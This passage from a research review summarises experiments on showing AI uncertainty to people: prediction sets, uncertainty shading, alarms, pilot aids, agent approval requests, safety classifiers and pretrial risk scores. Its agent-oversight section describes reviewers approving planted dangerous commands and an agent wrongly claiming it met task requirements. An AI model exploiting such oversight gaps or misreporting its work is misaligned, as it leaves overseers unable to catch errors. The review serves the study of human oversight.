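The method works because the right diagnosis for the new film also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the film comes from the same source as the other nine, this score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the right diagnosis. This holds even if the software's probabilities aren't calibrated, but software with poor probabilities needs longer sets to reach 80%.

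The guarantee holds on average over films, not for each film. Of 100 films, 80 might be easy and 20 hard. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 70 of the easy films and 10 of the hard ones, the overall rate is 80%, but a doctor looking at a hard film has only a 50% chance of seeing the right diagnosis in the set. The guarantee fails if the new films differ from the ones used to set the cut-off, for instance because the hospital has a different X-ray machine.

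### Sets compared with fixed lists

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from conformal sets, which are lists of possible answers whose length varies with the AI's uncertainty. Their 450 participants each did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. A third had no help, a third saw the AI's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The researchers set the cut-offs so that both kinds of list would contain the right answer about equally often. Everyone learned the right answer after each case.

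| Task | AI's first choice right | Average length of conformal sets | Right answer in conformal set | Right answer in top three | Gain in accuracy over top three, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83% | 1.7 | 94% | 95% | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67% | 2.5 | 92% | 94% | 0.4 |
| Names | 91% | 1.8 | 98% | 98% | 0.7 |

People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three on all three tasks, and also more accurate than people without help. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three. Another group, given longer sets averaging 2.8 emotions instead of 2.5, was right 56.9% of the time. Fewer of these longer sets had a single answer, and people used single-answer sets best.

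Most of the benefit therefore came from cases where the AI was sure. A set with one answer works much like a high confidence figure. No group saw the AI's first choice with such a figure, so the experiment can't show that sets are better than confidence figures. On the emotion and name tasks, people would have done better if they had always accepted the AI's first choice. They outperformed it only on the object task, and even there the sets made people less accurate on some objects that the AI recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries.

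Participants chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as the sets contained the right one, for example 92% of the time on the emotion task. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the length of the sets may help people see when they can trust one. But the matching rates don't show that people rejected the sets that lacked the right answer. Someone who ignored eight sets in 100 at random would produce the same match, and most of the sets they ignored would contain the right answer.

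Participants could also have misread the guarantee. The screen in the emotion task told them, "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" the emotions listed. The 92% figure was correct on average across the sets, but might have been too high for the longest ones.

### Ordinary and distorted images

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compares prediction sets with confidence figures more directly. The researchers asked 600 people to label 16 photos each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels and earning 25 cents for every correct one. Participants saw no prediction, the AI's first choice with a confidence figure, its ten most likely labels with a figure for each, or a conformal set without figures, designed to include the right label 95% of the time.

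Twelve of the 16 photos contained heavy distortions, such as blur, snow or frost, which were not in the AI's training data. The researchers also selected photos by how easy they were for the AI and how long the sets were. The table lists what the displays showed for the study's 80 photos.

| Photos | AI's first choice right | Right label in top ten | Right label in set | Average length of set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
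| Ordinary, easy for the AI | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 11 |
| Ordinary, hard for the AI | 9 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 30 |
| Distorted, easy for the AI | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 |
| Distorted, hard for the AI | 1 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 60 |

On ordinary photos, people were less accurate with sets of labels than with the AI's top choices. This is unsurprising for the easy photos, where the AI's first choice was always right and the set added an average of ten wrong labels. On distorted photos, people were more accurate with sets than with the other displays, most clearly when the sets were short.

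The last row of the table suggests why. When the AI's first choice was almost always wrong, people could at best learn from a low confidence figure that they should look elsewhere among 1,000 labels. A set narrowed the search to about 60 labels, and participants could hover over each label to see an example picture. Participants tended to follow the AI's predictions too readily, even when its confidence figures were poorly calibrated, so a wrong first choice with an inflated figure may have misled them.

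The choice of photos may have favoured the prediction sets. For distorted photos in general, the sets contained the right label only about 80% of the time, because the conformal guarantee does not cover images unlike those used to choose the cut-off. The sets also came without confidence figures, so the displays differed in more than one way. A list of labels with accurate probabilities might have worked better than either display.

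Participants didn't recognise where sets helped. When asked how much they would pay to use the same display again, they named roughly equal amounts for all three displays.

### Forcing people to choose from the set

People can ignore a good prediction set or pick the wrong answer from it. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested whether it helps to stop people from ignoring the set. The 2,751 participants sorted noisy images into 16 categories, such as boats, bears and clocks. In the strict version they had to choose from the set, while in the lenient version they could also select "Other" and name a different category.

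The strict version has an obvious cost, since a person can never be right if the set omits the answer. Her accuracy is therefore

accuracy = share of sets with the right answer × share of those in which she picks it

Suppose long sets of possible answers contain the right one 98% of the time, and a user picks it from 82% of the sets that contain it, for an accuracy of about 80%. Shorter sets might contain it 92% of the time, and she might pick it from 93% of those, for about 86%. If the developer shortens the sets until only 80% contain the right answer, her accuracy can't exceed 80%. The best length depends on how well people choose, so the researchers measured this for every set their method could produce. Among sets that contained the right answer, people chose more accurately from shorter ones, except on easy images.

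People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the AI 84.8%. People were more accurate with the strict version than with the lenient one across the whole range of useful cut-offs. In the lenient version, they seldom found the right answer when the set omitted it, and more often gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. Some of those errors would have happened in the strict version too, because people can also choose wrongly within a set.

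The strict version improves the result but doesn't help people judge when the AI is wrong, because it takes that decision away from them. The participants were recruited online and had no special knowledge of the images. A doctor who has examined a child may know something the software doesn't, and she would need a way to override a set that left out an obvious fracture.

### What a set leaves out

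Even a rational doctor may not know how to act on a prediction set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that decision theory does not determine the best way to use a set, because the set does not show how likely each of its members is. Film B above had a 25% chance of some kind of fracture. A film with a 22% chance of no fracture and a 75% chance of a growth-plate fracture would produce the same set, although its chance of some kind of fracture is 78%. With the earlier splinting threshold of one-third, the doctor should send the first child home and splint the second.

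Showing calibrated probabilities avoids this problem. A set is more attractive when the probabilities are unreliable but the developer has enough known cases to choose a cut-off.

A display can also lose information by replacing probabilities with colours. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026), 104 people answered customer emails by choosing from eight prepared replies that an AI had ranked. One group saw a decimal number beside each reply, and the other saw a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked the right reply second.

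| First and second scores | Traffic lights | Right with decimals | Right with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

Participants who saw lights did worse when the right reply was marked red and better when the two replies were shown as equally good. Markus and colleagues suggest that the lights caused these opposite results. If so, the choice of cut-offs matters as much as the choice between numbers and colours, but two emails are too few to establish this. The groups also differed, for no clear reason, on an email where the AI's first choice was right, and the study had no group without an uncertainty display.

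### Marks on words and claims

A chatbot's answer may contain one doubtful statement among several reliable ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing this uncertainty in a study of 192 people, with 48 in each group. Participants answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could open the links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

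One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single figure for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that divided the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own figure. The fourth saw the answer with words shaded red according to how unlikely the model had been to generate them.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
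|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Single figure | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Claims and arguments | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Marking words made people about 6 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI, whether its answer was right or wrong. People did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Half the answers were wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. If 90% had been right, the same shift would have raised accuracy by about 5 points without helping anyone spot errors.

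A few red words may have made the rest of the answer look safe. Readers may have been wrong to trust the shading in this way, because word probabilities partly measure confidence in the wording. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, by contrast, highlighting uncertain words tended to reduce reliance on both good and bad advice. Whether highlighting raises or lowers reliance seems to depend on the task and the display, but neither study shows that it makes people better at relying on good advice and rejecting bad advice.

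The diagram of claims did not change participants' agreement with the AI, but it reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without a display, and they also opened fewer links. Their searches were better targeted, since they searched on 16% of questions when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, while the group without a display showed no significant difference. The diagram may have saved people some unnecessary checks, although it did not make their final answers more accurate.

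People who saw the diagram or the single figure were also less confident in their own answers, by 0.3 and 0.2 points on a five-point scale. None of the displays significantly affected accuracy. The questions were often too hard to settle by checking, and the model was often confident when it was wrong, as Villavicencio and colleagues note. The displays also estimated uncertainty differently. The model generated the figures for claims and whole answers itself, while the shading came from its word probabilities. The differences between the groups may therefore reflect the quality of the estimates as well as their level of detail.

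### Noise in the data and gaps in knowledge

Uncertainty can come from noise or from a lack of knowledge. Two children with identical X-rays may heal at different speeds, and more training data would not remove this variation. Researchers call the resulting uncertainty aleatoric. If the software's prediction is uncertain because its training data included few children under five, the uncertainty is epistemic, and more data from that age group would reduce it.

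In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) tested how people respond to two sources of uncertainty, noise and gaps in knowledge. The 240 participants predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. Showing either source reduced reliance on the AI compared with showing none, and showing noise reduced it more. Participants were also modestly more satisfied with the system and found it more useful when it communicated its uncertainty. The overall drop in reliance does not show that participants relied less on the worst predictions in particular.

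The stronger response to noise is also hard to justify. Noise affects the person's estimate as much as the AI's, so it gives her no reason to prefer her own. Suppose her errors are independent of the AI's, apart from the noise they share. If she wants to keep her average squared error as small as possible, the weight she should give the AI is

weight on AI = h² ÷ (h² + a²)

where h is the typical size of her own error and a that of the AI's, both without the noise. If h is $2,000 and a is $1,000, the AI deserves a weight of 80%, however noisy insurance costs are. If a gap in the AI's knowledge raises a to $2,000, the weight falls to 50%. A rational participant would therefore rely on the AI less because of gaps in its knowledge than because of noise, the reverse of what Asrzad and colleagues found. People may take noise as a sign that the AI is bad at the task, when it means that the task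 is hard for everyone.

Noise should affect other decisions, such as how much money to set aside for medical bills. Someone needs a larger reserve if costs vary widely, even if she fully accepts the AI's prediction. An experiment that measures only how closely people follow the prediction would miss this benefit of showing uncertainty.

### Compared with a single confidence figure

Of these displays, prediction sets have the best evidence of improving decisions, but only under some conditions. To correct an error, a person has to recognise that the AI's answer may be wrong and then find a better one. A confidence figure can help only with the first step. That was not enough in the income experiment, because people's own answers were on average no better than the AI's. A prediction set also offers alternatives, which helped when photos were distorted.

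In the same comparison, a single figure was enough for ordinary photos, where the AI's first choice was more often right and the additional labels in a set hindered people. A developer could combine the two by showing one answer when the AI is sure and a short list when it is not. Conformal sets already do this to some extent, and people in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues used them better than lists of fixed length.

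For a yes-or-no question, a set offers no new alternatives. If the software only distinguishes "fracture" from "no fracture", the set contains either one answer or both, and a set with both shows the doctor only that the prediction is uncertain. To help her find a fracture she missed, the software would have to show her where on the film to look.

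## Studies of people supervising automated systems and AI agents

In most of the experiments so far, an AI gave advice on one case at a time and nothing happened until the person decided. A supervisor often has less time, because an automated system may already be acting, or a software agent may be about to delete a file, while she has several other alerts to check.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of autonomy that shows how the supervisor's job changes. At the lowest tier, the system can only read or suggest, and a person does the work. Two tiers up, it carries out multi-step tasks, but a person approves every important action. A loan agent at this tier would pause before each change to the bank's records. At the next tier, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.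 At the highest tier, it acts without approval, and a person finds out afterwards.

When an agent asks for help only if it is uncertain, its confidence determines which cases a person sees. Its supervisor never sees the errors it makes with high confidence, whereas a doctor looks at every X-ray regardless of what the software reports.

A supervisor of many actions also has to decide which to check first. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) summarises theories of monitoring in which people attend to the information they expect to be most valuable for their task. For example, a supervisor might have time to inspect only one of two pending actions. One has a 20% chance of being wrong, and an error would do 10 units of harm. The other has a 1% chance of being wrong, and an error would do 1,000 units of harm. If she always catches an error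 in the action she inspects, inspecting the first prevents 2 units of harm on average and inspecting the second prevents 10. If she saw only their confidence figures, 80% and 99%, she would inspect the first. A doctor who reads one kind of X-ray can assume that errors are all roughly as harmful, but a supervisor of many kinds of action can't rank them without knowing how serious each error would be.

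### Pilots and an icing aid

Showing pilots an automated aid's confidence case by case has improved their performance in a simulator. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a neural network that helps pilots detect and handle in-flight icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

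Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. Participants in the income experiment, where an accurate confidence figure brought no measurable gain, did not have that option. A pilot who follows bad advice can notice that the aircraft isn't recovering and try something else, and she may do so sooner if she knows the aid's confidence was low.

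The display also encouraged a crude rule. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that many of the pilots reported always rejecting low-confidence advice, even when it was right. Following this rule makes a pilot with no other evidence less accurate if low-confidence advice is right more than half the time.

Both groups had some information about reliability, so the experiment compares a constant figure with a varying one. The results support showing the varying figure, at least to experts who can see the effects of their actions within seconds. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had 15 pilots.

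### Diverting six aircraft at once

A likelihood can also help a supervisor divide attention. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues studied a NASA program that recommends where to land when an aircraft can't use its planned airport. Twelve airline pilots each worked through six scenarios, playing a ground operator who had to divert six aircraft under time pressure.

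The best airport available offered an 80 to 100% chance of landing at the first attempt for half the aircraft, and a 40 to 65% chance for the other half. In some scenarios the pilots saw just the recommended airport and basic facts about it. In others they also saw the chance of success, and in the rest they saw both the chance and the planner's reasons. The table shows how often they looked into other airports.

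| Display | Low-risk aircraft | High-risk aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 74% | 73% |
| Chance of success added | 38% | 76% |
| Chance and reasons added | 37% | 78% |

Without the figure, pilots searched equally often for both kinds of aircraft, although they had all the underlying data. When they saw the figure, they searched half as often for the low-risk ones. They also checked the weather reports and charts behind the recommendation less often, in 28 to 44% of cases compared with 62 to 65%. Trust was highest when pilots saw the reasons and lowest when they saw only the recommendation.

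Pilots accepted fewer recommendations for high-risk aircraft (73 to 86%, depending on the display) than for low-risk ones (79 to 95%). The paper's summary reports that agreement rose with more information and that pilots checked the underlying data more when risk was high, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The researchers call the figure a risk statement, but it was worded as the chance of success, and failure meant a second landing attempt, not a crash. It wasn't a confidence figure for the recommendation either, since the planner could be right that an airport was the best available even if the chance of landing there was only 55%.

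Sadler and colleagues were puzzled that pilots seemed to believe the estimates but doubted that the planner had found the best airport when risk was high. The pilots may have searched more when they had more to gain. If the recommended airport offers a 95% chance, another can improve on it by at most 5 percentage points, but at 55% the possible improvement is 45 points. In the experiment, pilots could not have found an airport that the planner rated higher, because it always recommended the best option it could find. For the same reason, the study can't show whether pilots who checked less would have missed a bad recommendation.

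### Two-state and graded alarms

Many supervisors work with alarms that have only two states. Designers usually set the threshold low so that the alarm misses few dangerous events, but most alarms are then false. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, describe the resulting cry-wolf effect, in which operators lose trust in the alarm and respond to it more slowly or less often.

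A graded alarm has one or more levels between no alarm and a full alarm. Suppose a sensor takes 100,000 readings, 100 of which coincide with a real fault. A low threshold catches 99 of the faults but also sets off the alarm on 2% of the normal readings, or 1,998 times, so about 5% of alarms are real. A high threshold catches only 80 faults but sets off only 100 false alarms, so 44% of alarms are real. A graded alarm can use both thresholds, with a "warning" above the higher one and a "caution" between the two. Warnings are then real 44% of the time and cautions 1% of the time, so an operator can respond to warnings at once and look into cautions when she has time.

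The evidence for graded alarms is mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments in which three alarm levels worked better than two, and others in which showing an aid's degree of certainty had no benefit.

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss tested how people respond to a graded signal. They had 41 students look at simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then showed its confidence that an enemy target was present, as a yellow bar for 25%, orange for 50% or red for 75%. The bars were accurate, so three-quarters of the images with a red bar contained a target. The students decided whether there was a target and then learned whether they were right. The table gives the results for the clearer images, 24 at each confidence level.

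| Aid's confidence | Images on which students reported a target | False reports, as a share of images without a target |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18.4 | 63% |
| 50% | 12.5 | 40% |
| 25% | 8.2 | 26% |

Without an aid, students reported a target on 36% of the images that had none. The rate was higher with red bars, which Spain and Bliss regard as a drawback of showing confidence and compare to automation bias. But leaning towards "target" makes sense when three in four images contain one, even though it produces more false reports.

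The students seem to have given the aid too little weight. Judging by the averages, they were right about 70% of the time whether the bar was red or yellow. Someone who ignored the images and always answered "target" at red and "no target" at yellow would have been right 75% of the time.

The experiment did not test a two-state alarm, but its design shows that one could lose useful information. An alarm that sounded at all three levels would have been right on half the images. Half of all the images contained a target, so the alarm would not have helped the students judge which ones did.

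The aid's description also affected students' reports when the images were poor. Some students read that the aid was highly advanced, others that it was obsolete. With a red bar, the first group reported a target on 20.3 of 24 images and the second on 17.8, although the bar meant the same for both.

Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort products with the help of a red or green cue. They designed the task so that people working alone would be right about 80% of the time. The cue was right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the other half. Students relied too little on the better cue, although feedback helped, and they also followed the worse one, even with feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate who should get a share of the decisions, regardless of who is better at the task.

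### Confidence compared with reasons

A supervisor who doubts a recommendation because of an alert still has to find out whether it is wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore compared confidence information with information about an aid's reasoning. They asked 131 students to send one of two unmanned vehicles on each of 200 missions. The best choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions along the route. The aid recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

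On half the missions, the display showed only how heavily the aid weighted each factor. On the other half, it also showed how the aid had made its calculations and how it predicted the conditions would affect each vehicle. Sixty-seven of the students also saw on every mission whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

Seeing the reasoning made students more accurate and faster, lowered their perceived workload, and raised their trust. The confidence labels had no overall effect on any of these measures and didn't make the reasoning more useful.

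When a label showed that the aid was only somewhat confident, students took longer and rejected more of its recommendations, both wrong and right ones. An example with invented numbers shows how this can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose that 65 of 100 low-confidence recommendations are right. Without the label, a student accepts 60 of these and rejects 15 of the 35 wrong ones, so she makes 75 correct decisions. With the label, she accepts 52 of the right ones and rejects 23 of the wrong ones. She avoids eight more of the aid's errors but rejects eight more good recommendations, so she still makes 75 correct decisions.

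Showing the aid's reasoning can help more because people can see which of the doubtful recommendations are wrong. The students had everything they needed to judge that reasoning, but supervisors of complex systems often don't. More information can also backfire. Tatasciore and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which it made people more inclined to agree with an aid, and one in which it made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

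*Transparent systems, opaque results* also reports no benefit from confidence estimates, in an experiment where people used an aid's recommendations to solve collision problems. The icing study is more encouraging. Its pilots were experts, and they could correct a wrong decision in flight.

### Approval requests from software agents

Developers of software agents commonly keep a person in control by having the agent ask before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent required approval by default for every file change and shell command. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective approach in Magentic-UI, an interface for web-browsing agents. It asks for approval only before an action that the user can't undo, so the presence or absence of a request labels the action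 as higher or lower risk.

Frequent requests for approval can lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. About a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

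An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only the dangerous commands will approve 99.9% of them all. To find out whether reviewers catch dangerous commands, researchers have to know which commands are dangerous.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At one point in each coding session, an approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Even early in a session, testers rejected only about 17% of such commands, and after 50 or more requests they rejected only about 5%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work.

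In August 2026, Anthropic made a different system the default for most individual and team subscribers. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, checks each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent returns to asking for approval. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved.

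This comparison covers only dangerous commands, and a program that blocked everything would catch all of them. The classifier's false alarm rate therefore matters too, but Anthropic does not report it. Anthropic also tested its own product, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0, for something the user could easily undo, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. But users chose their own settings, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

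The figures are also relevant to rating an agent's autonomy. An agent whose users click "approve" without reading is in practice acting alone, and Hsu and colleagues write that a company's claim about an agent's autonomy tier fails if its approval logs show users accepting requests reflexively.

### A score for each action

Some schemes give every action of an agent a numerical risk score. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, use a language model to rate an action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy, fairness and security. If a dimension applies in several contexts, the scheme first takes a weighted average of their ratings. It then combines the dimensions:

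score = 100 × Σ (weight × rating) ÷ Σ weight

In the sample settings, the agent acts without asking when an action's score is below 30. Actions scoring from 30 to 60 require safeguards, and the agent refers any action scoring above 60 to a person.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder of customer records. The deletion is rated 1.0 on one dimension and 0.1 on each of four others, all with equal weight. The score is 100 × 1.4 ÷ 5, or 28, so the agent goes ahead. If the first dimension had four times the weight of each of the others, the score would be 100 × 4.4 ÷ 8, or 55, and the same action would need safeguards.

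The score of 28 is not a confidence figure because it isn't a probability. A developer can check whether 80% of the outputs marked "80% confident" are right, but couldn't use outcomes to show that 28 should have been 35. An action with a score of 60 isn't necessarily twice as likely to do harm as one with a score of 30.

Averaging can hide a serious problem from a developer who applies only the thresholds, as it does with the folder. Satta Chiris and Mishra therefore add a measure, from 0 to 100, of how unevenly the risk is spread across dimensions. They advise looking more closely at the outliers when the overall score is low but the spread is high. The folder's spread is 72.

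The scheme handles doubt separately by asking a person for help when the context is ambiguous or the ratings are inconclusive. This is sensible, since Satta Chiris and Mishra conclude that language models alone can't reliably evaluate risk in most contexts.

### People who check an agent's work

A supervisor can also check the result after the agent has finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that made an automatic check fail, and in the remaining two it had a fault that the check missed. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

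In one of these tasks, a program had to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example didn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the program returned the full charge instead of zero.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults (28%) in the first half of the session. They then saw how their solutions had performed, and in the second half they fixed 18 of 35 (51%). The share of faults fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

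Their confidence in the final program hardly changed, averaging 4.17 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first half and 4.09 in the second. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained and a rating was available. This is the supervisors' confidence in their own work, not the agent's, but it also matters because someone who feels sure has no reason to check again.

Few participants had skipped checking altogether. The table shows how far they got with the 71 hidden faults.

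| Step | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the automatic check | 65 |
| Examined something the task could plausibly get wrong | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways. The largest loss was at the second step. In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code without naming anything specific. A warning that the code might be wrong would probably not have helped them much, because they were already checking it and needed to know what to test.

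Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. People seemed to become more careful for a while after seeing the agent fail. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed another task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this finding is tentative.

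A clearer display of an agent's work may make people more confident without making them better at finding its errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at a large technology company, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI, which lists every step of the agent's work with screenshots. One task was to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent had guessed the price of a child's ticket. Half the participants affected by the guess noticed it.

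The second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may partly explain the differences. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process had looked reasonable.

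Only the third study measured confidence as well as accuracy. Participants judged four answers with the original list of steps and four with an improved display that linked the checklist to the evidence.

| Measure | Original | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

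Going by the reported averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The improved display saved time but did not help them catch more errors, and the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer rejections of right answers. With so few participants, the true effect on accuracy could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. The rise in overall confidence is also uncertain, and the rise among people who accepted wrong answers is only slightly better supported.

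The green ticks in the checklist may be to blame. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement received a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. The display had no confidence figure, but one participant said that with the tick "it just seems like it's 100% confident".

### Whether risk labels have been tested

None of these agent studies showed people the same actions with and without risk labels. It is therefore unclear whether a red label on the request, such as "deletes data permanently", would have helped Anthropic's testers catch more than 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

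The flight-planner study comes closest to isolating the effect of showing a figure, because pilots saw the same kinds of diversion with and without a likelihood. The figure changed where they looked, but it was a chance of success rather than a confidence score, and the study included no bad recommendations for them to catch.

Other experiments have made risk part of the task. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, set out to measure how decision risk affects accuracy, workload and how often people verify an aid's advice. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes a similar task in which 73 students saw the decision risk while choosing between unmanned vehicles. But raising the stakes of a decision does not by itself test whether a label helps people notice them.

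A test of labels for agents would also have to include many harmless actions. If one request in three had a red label and nearly all of those requests were safe, users would probably learn to ignore the labels, as operators do with false alarms. Users might still pay attention to a label that appeared on one request in 200, but the classifier would then have to avoid missing harmful requests among the other 199.

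## Risk scores in courts, child protection and medicine

Some judges, social workers and radiologists see a risk score before they decide about a person's freedom, family or health. They usually know things about the case that the score leaves out, and most have goals besides accurate prediction. A professional who goes against a score may therefore be making a mistake, correcting an error in the score, or acting on something the score does not measure.

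### Lay people in the judge's place

After an arrest in the United States, a court decides whether to release the defendant until trial. In many places, the judge sees a score for the chance that the defendant, if released, will miss a court date or be arrested again. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) ran a randomised online experiment to test how lay people use such a score. Each of the 554 participants read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance of either event to the nearest 10%. One group also saw a statistical model's estimate as a percentage.

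Participants earned up to 8 cents per defendant, depending on the Brier score of their estimate, so they earned the most on average by stating what they believed.

Participants who saw the model's estimates still predicted less accurately than the model alone. More confident participants tended to do worse, and participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

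Green and Chen measured the score's influence by comparing the two groups' average estimates for the same defendant:

influence = (average with score − average without score) ÷ (score − average without score)

A score's influence is how far it moves people's average estimate toward it, as a fraction of the original gap. If people without the score answer 40% on average, the score is 60%, and people who see it answer 50%, its influence is 0.5. When the score was higher than the average estimate made without it, its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a risk above the score if the defendant was Black.

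The experiment gave people little chance to improve on the model, because the profiles contained only the five facts the model used, such as age and previous arrests, plus race and gender. A judge might also know that the defendant has a job to lose or a relative who will drive him to court. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen argue that researchers should study the whole setting in which people use a model, as well as the model itself.

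### Judges who receive a recommendation

Many courts turn the score into a recommendation, which judges sometimes reject more often than they follow. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring risk assessments in all pretrial release decisions. According to an evaluation that Green and Chen summarise, the assessment recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants. The share of defendants released this way rose slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. Even at the peak, judges must have rejected at least 61% of these recommendations (55 of every 90). The evaluation compared release rates before and after the policy change, so other events may have affected them, but the gap between 90% and 35% doesn't depend on that comparison.

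How often judges depart from a recommendation doesn't show how much it influences them, because a judge may reach the same decision without having read it. A randomised trial can show how judges decide without the recommendation. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai and colleagues analysed a trial in which a judge saw risk scores and a recommendation in randomly chosen pretrial cases but not in the others. Showing them had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge may have paid little attention to them, or may usually have reached the same decision anyway. Stricter decisions in some cases could also have offset more lenient ones in others. Another judge might have responded differently, and because the scores and the recommendation appeared together, the trial can't show the effect of either alone.

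Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found a larger effect in a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that mistakes have less serious consequences for a judge who has a recommendation, because part of the blame can fall on the algorithm.

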